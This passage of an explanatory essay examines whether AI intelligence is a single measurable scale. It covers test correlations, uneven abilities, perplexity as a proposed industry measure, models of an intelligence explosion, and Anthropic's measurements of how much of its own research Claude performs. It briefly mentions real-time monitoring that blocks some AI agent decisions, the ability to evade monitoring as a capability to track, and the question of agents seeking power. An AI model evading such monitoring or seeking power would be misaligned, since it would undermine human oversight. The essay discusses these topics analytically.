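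of the variance. That is twice the share in the earlier example of ten tests that correlate at 0.3. Yet among models of the same year the correlations are zero, and knowing which of two rivals is better at maths says nothing about which is better at translation.

The abilities of real models from the same year may well correlate too. However, Alexander's comparison runs from GPT-2 to GPT-6, so it has this problem. It supports the claim that AI as a whole has become more intelligent, but gives much weaker support for inferring an individual model's other abilities from one of them, as we do with people.

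### Better at everything and still uneven

Critics of a single scale often point to *jaggedness*: AI systems are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Language models that could outscore law graduates on the bar exam were far from able to practise law and kept losing at noughts and crosses. We would be astonished to meet a person like that. One explanation is that models become good at what they practise, and their training data contain much more of some kinds of practice than others, an imbalance that more computation would not correct.

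Jaggedness and a strong common factor can exist together. As researchers train larger models, the error rate on a given kind of task often falls roughly as a power of the computation used:

E = αF^(−β)

where F is the computation, α sets the starting level and β says how quickly the error falls. The value of β differs between tasks. Take two tasks on which a model makes errors 40% of the time, with β = 0.1 for one and β = 0.3 for the other. A thousand times more computation cuts the first error rate by half, to 20%, and the second to an eighth, or 5%. The model has improved at both, so its scores rise together and add to the positive correlation. It has also become more uneven, since the error rates were equal before and are now 15 points apart.

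So it is safer to compare models with their predecessors than with people. GPT-6 comes out ahead of GPT-3 however we weight the tasks, roughly like the animal that did better than the ant in both desert and forest. The result of comparing a model with a person depends on the weights as long as the person does better at a fair number of tasks.

### Predicting text as a measure of intelligence

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that the whole industry track a single measure, *perplexity*, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, says that the various techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him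 as saying that such a measure "could give us a shared benchmark for general intelligence". Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

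log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

and lower is better. Researchers also call this quantity the *pretraining loss*, after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when models reach about 0.68 to 0.70.

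Pachocki's claim goes further than Alexander's because it names a cause, better prediction, for correlations that Alexander can leave unexplained. If Pachocki is right, prediction plays the role in machines that a general cause of *g* would play in people, and improving it will improve most other abilities as well.

The measure has technical problems. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. If a model gives a word a probability of one quarter, the loss (the negative natural log of the probability) is 1.39 when the word is a single token, but averages 0.69 per token when the word is two tokens with a probability of one half each, even though the model has predicted the word equally well. Comparing models from the same company is safer, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity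 As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of unseen text.

Even within one company, perplexity and ability do not always improve together. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all the progress in that period came from work done after pretraining. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. Radar Digital reports that measures of what the models can do have not accelerated as much. That difference is hard to interpret, because neither scale has units that reliably represent equal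 steps in ability.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it as the basis for a limit. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own capabilities index:

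| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four models but ranks third on the index. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The index scores come from tests with different set-ups, so the smaller gaps may mean little, but a 22-point gap is hard to explain that way.

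According to oaoage, Kaplan also warns that developers could change a model's loss figure by training or testing it differently, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He would rather combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His figures are a strong argument against treating prediction as the only source of machine intelligence, but a weaker one against summing up machine intelligence in one number, because he relies on such a number, the AECI, to show what perplexity misses.

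## Whether an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea

Alexander ends his argument by returning to strength. Suppose a box takes a lot of strength to open and has steroids inside. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger. Similarly, designing AI systems takes intelligence, so an AI with enough of it could design a more intelligent AI. The story about the box makes sense even though strength is only a bundle of correlations, and Alexander thinks the story about AI does too.

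One reader objected that the box gives an increase in strength, not an explosion. An explosion would need a pile of boxes, each requiring a slightly different level of strength, and even then the reader could not see how the growth would be exponential.

Whether a pile of boxes is enough to keep the process going depends on how much more strength each box requires than the last. Suppose someone starts with a strength of 100, the first box requires a strength of 100, and the steroids in each box add 10. If each box requires 8 more than the one before, the person has 110 when the second requires 108, and 120 when the third requires 116. The margin grows by 2 each time, so the process continues. If each box requires 12 more, the second requires 112, and the person is stuck at 110.

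Even when the process continues, strength rises by only 10 an hour if every box takes an hour to open. But a stronger person might open boxes faster. If doubling your strength halves the time per box, strength grows at 10% an hour, which is exponential. Now suppose that each box also adds 10% to the person's strength instead of a fixed 10, and that the boxes don't get harder faster than the person gets stronger. The first box takes 1 hour, the second 1/1.1 hours, the third 1/1.1² hours, and the time for an endless pile adds up to only

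1/(1 − 1/1.1) = 11 hours

So the reader is right about one box, but a pile of them can produce exponential growth or something faster.

### How fast the feedback runs

A simple equation covers all these cases:

dI/dt = cIᵏ

Here I is intelligence (or strength), t is time, c is a constant, and k measures how much the present level of intelligence speeds up further gains. The steady gain of 10 an hour corresponds to k = 0, the gain of 10% an hour to k = 1, and the endless pile to k = 2.

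Growth is slower than exponential when k is below 1 and exponential when k is 1. When k is above 1, I becomes infinite after a finite time, so in practice the equation must stop being true before then. Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 1 per year. After ten years, I is 36 if k = ½ and about 22,000 if k = 1. If k = 2, I becomes infinite after one year.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, examines philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which the speed of progress equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. If effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, the speed of progress is proportional to intelligence, so k, the exponent on intelligence, is 1. If difficulty is instead inversely proportional to intelligence, k is 2. In Bostrom's example of this second case, intelligence approaches infinity as time approaches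 18 months.

### An order is not a scale

This is meaningful only if we can measure I, and a bundle of correlations gives us only a rough order. Suppose five generations of AI score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 on some index, which is exponential growth. If we count doublings instead, they score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear growth. Both scales rank the generations the same way, so we can't tell from the order alone which is right.

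IQ can't measure how many times more intelligent one person is than another, because it is based on how people rank against each other. Someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100. The LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that the closest machine equivalent of IQ is the logarithm of the effective computation behind the machine. On that scale, exponential growth in computation produces only linear growth in intelligence.

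The claim that AI could design more intelligent AI requires only that we can rank systems by intelligence, and Alexander's account of intelligence lets us do that. Claiming that this would happen *ever faster* also requires a quantity with meaningful units, such as research output. For example, we could measure how long developers take to halve the computation needed to train a model to a given standard. If successive halvings take 12, 6 and 3 months, progress is accelerating, and if the pattern continued, an endless series of halvings would take only two years. If they take 12, 18 and 27 months, progress is slowing. The length of a month does not depend on what intelligence is, so an explosion defined this way is a coherent idea.

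### The argument without the word "intelligence"

According to the tweet, such arguments become "much weaker" when restated in terms of separate capacities. Restated this way, the argument might be that AI research requires, among other things, the ability to write code, propose ideas, design experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next, and that AI systems could come to match human researchers at all of these. They could then help to build systems that are better at the same things, and those systems could help to build even better ones.

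That version is as coherent as the original. Thorstad notes that the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the idea of an intelligence explosion in 2010, said his argument would work as well with another term in place of "intelligence". The tweet's author also wondered how a set of capacities could amplify itself. A reader of Alexander's post gave the example of schoolchildren with larger vocabularies, who learn more from the same text and so pull further ahead.

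The restated argument is less probable because a list of capacities, unlike the word "intelligence", doesn't suggest that they will arrive more or less together. Suppose that AI research requires eight capacities, and that each has a 90% chance of being within reach of AI by some date. If the eight are independent, the chance that AI will have them all by then is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If they always arrive together, it is 90%.

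A commenter on LessWrong thought "slightly weaker" was a fairer description than "much weaker". The general improvement from one generation of models to the next supports this view, though the models' uneven abilities support the tweet. One lagging ability can hold back the rest. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up without limit but the remaining tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

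Making AI research ten times faster would still be an enormous change, so "slightly weaker" seems right for the claim that AI could greatly speed up the research. The claim that the process would keep accelerating without human help requires every capacity on the list, so "much weaker" is closer for that one.

### Winning, wanting and using tools

Some readers suspected that people defend a modest concept of intelligence and then rely on a stronger one, in which the more intelligent always prevail. Thorstad found a different shift in meaning, in an argument by Chalmers that uses an example about design ability to support a claim about intelligence. Chalmers argued that a small difference in ability enabled Alan Turing to design a computer when an average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much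 less able to design intelligent machines.

The mathematician I. J. Good avoided this problem in the 1960s by defining an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities, including the design of machines. But his definition requires skill at designing machines, which a correlation between abilities only makes likely, so he would still have to show that anyone can build such a machine.

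One reader pointed out that chimpanzees are smarter than cows but have been much less successful in evolutionary terms, which is a good reason not to claim that the more intelligent party always prevails. Another reader replied that people who worry about AI speak of existential *risk*, not certainty, so they only have to show a chance of disaster. An intelligence explosion does not itself require the more intelligent party to prevail.

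A related objection is that *agency*, the ability to pursue goals over time, need not come with intelligence. One reader said that expecting intelligent machines to have agency is like expecting them to grow lungs because every intelligent being we have met has lungs. Alexander replied in the comments that people will program AI to do something, because it would be useless otherwise, and that an AI told to make paperclips could make more of them if it had more power. Developers have since built agency into their products. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined over a billion decisions that AI agents made in August 2026, and that its real-time monitoring blocked about one in 47,000. Whether such agents would seek power is a separate question, but a lack of agency is unlikely to prevent an intelligence explosion.

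Other critics say that human power comes more from tools and cooperation than from intelligence. One reader wrote that if Mike Tyson and somebody's grandmother each have to move a heap of earth, it matters a lot whether the grandmother owns an excavator. The reader also noted that the peoples of the Americas and the Old World separated thousands of years before either took up farming, yet both built cities fairly soon after they began to farm. This suggests that people did not have to become more intelligent before they could build civilisations.

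Vinding similarly argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that new machines come out of a large system of advanced tools, and that human ingenuity is only one part of it. Computers already do calculations for designers that no human could do, and this has led to continued growth but no abrupt explosion.

AI systems can also use tools and work in groups. One reader imagined thousands of copies of a very smart AI working day and night, though another doubted that the copies would avoid the communication problems of human teams. The objection is strong against stories in which a single machine overtakes the rest of the world by thinking alone. It is weaker against the feedback argument if we measure research output, which includes the contribution of tools and teams. But Vinding's history shows that machines can help improve machines for decades without an explosion, so we cannot infer one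 from a feedback loop alone.

### Thorstad's case against rapid growth

Thorstad disputes the truth of the intelligence explosion idea but not its coherence. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that AI may approach the human level. He doubts that very fast growth would last until machines were many times more intelligent than people. Exponential growth alone is not enough, because at 2% a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

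Fast growth often ends early. Thorstad mentions a 1960 model which implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had been. The UN instead expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He gives several reasons to expect the same of AI. He considers the claim extraordinary, so he wants strong evidence for it. A single bottleneck could hold up the whole process, and physical limits will rule out some improvements, since the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Good ideas also become harder to find, because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s.

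His figures for computer chips are less discouraging than they look. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years while research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Spread over 21 or 22 doublings, that fall means each doubling needed only about 14% more research effort than the last. Chip companies supplied the extra effort by spending more and employing more people, whereas in an intelligence explosion the improved AI would have to supply it. As with the boxes, the outcome depends on whether each improvement adds more research ability than the next one requires.

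Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Transistor counts rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computation has brought only linear gains in players' ratings. But the standard chess rating is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten. A linear rise in the rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and we cannot tell from games which of the two better represents intelligence.

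Thorstad is more convincing when he says that the burden of proof is on those who predict an intelligence explosion. He objects, for example, that Bostrom took advances in computing as evidence that progress was getting easier by assuming that research effort had stayed roughly constant, when it had grown enormously. Alexander's possibility proof does not meet that burden, and he did not intend it to.

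### Measuring AI's share of AI research

Developers have begun to measure the feedback directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in each on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement).

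By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work but did none of it with full autonomy.

That is a very fast change, even allowing for Claude having rated itself. However, the share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The actual effect could be smaller, because AI-led work still takes time, or larger, because AI also helps with most of the rest.

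A harder question is whether AI can invent new techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best efforts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement.

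This comparison covered only one technique, and it was hard for the models because the technique was a published human success and nobody counted the failed human attempts. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a report of two case studies, describes a similar pattern. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and a large computing budget. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. According to the report, most benchmarks miss this weakness because they test narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

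So AI has gained the capacities on the list at different rates. It has advanced fastest in engineering and is further behind in finding ideas and judging results, although its judgement is improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

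The same article gives a growth rate in meaningful units. The length of task that AI can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes people, used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. The doubling time would shrink if k were above 1, but it would also shrink if companies were simply spending more each year. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how much of the acceleration came from AI's own research. That may become more difficult, because the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).
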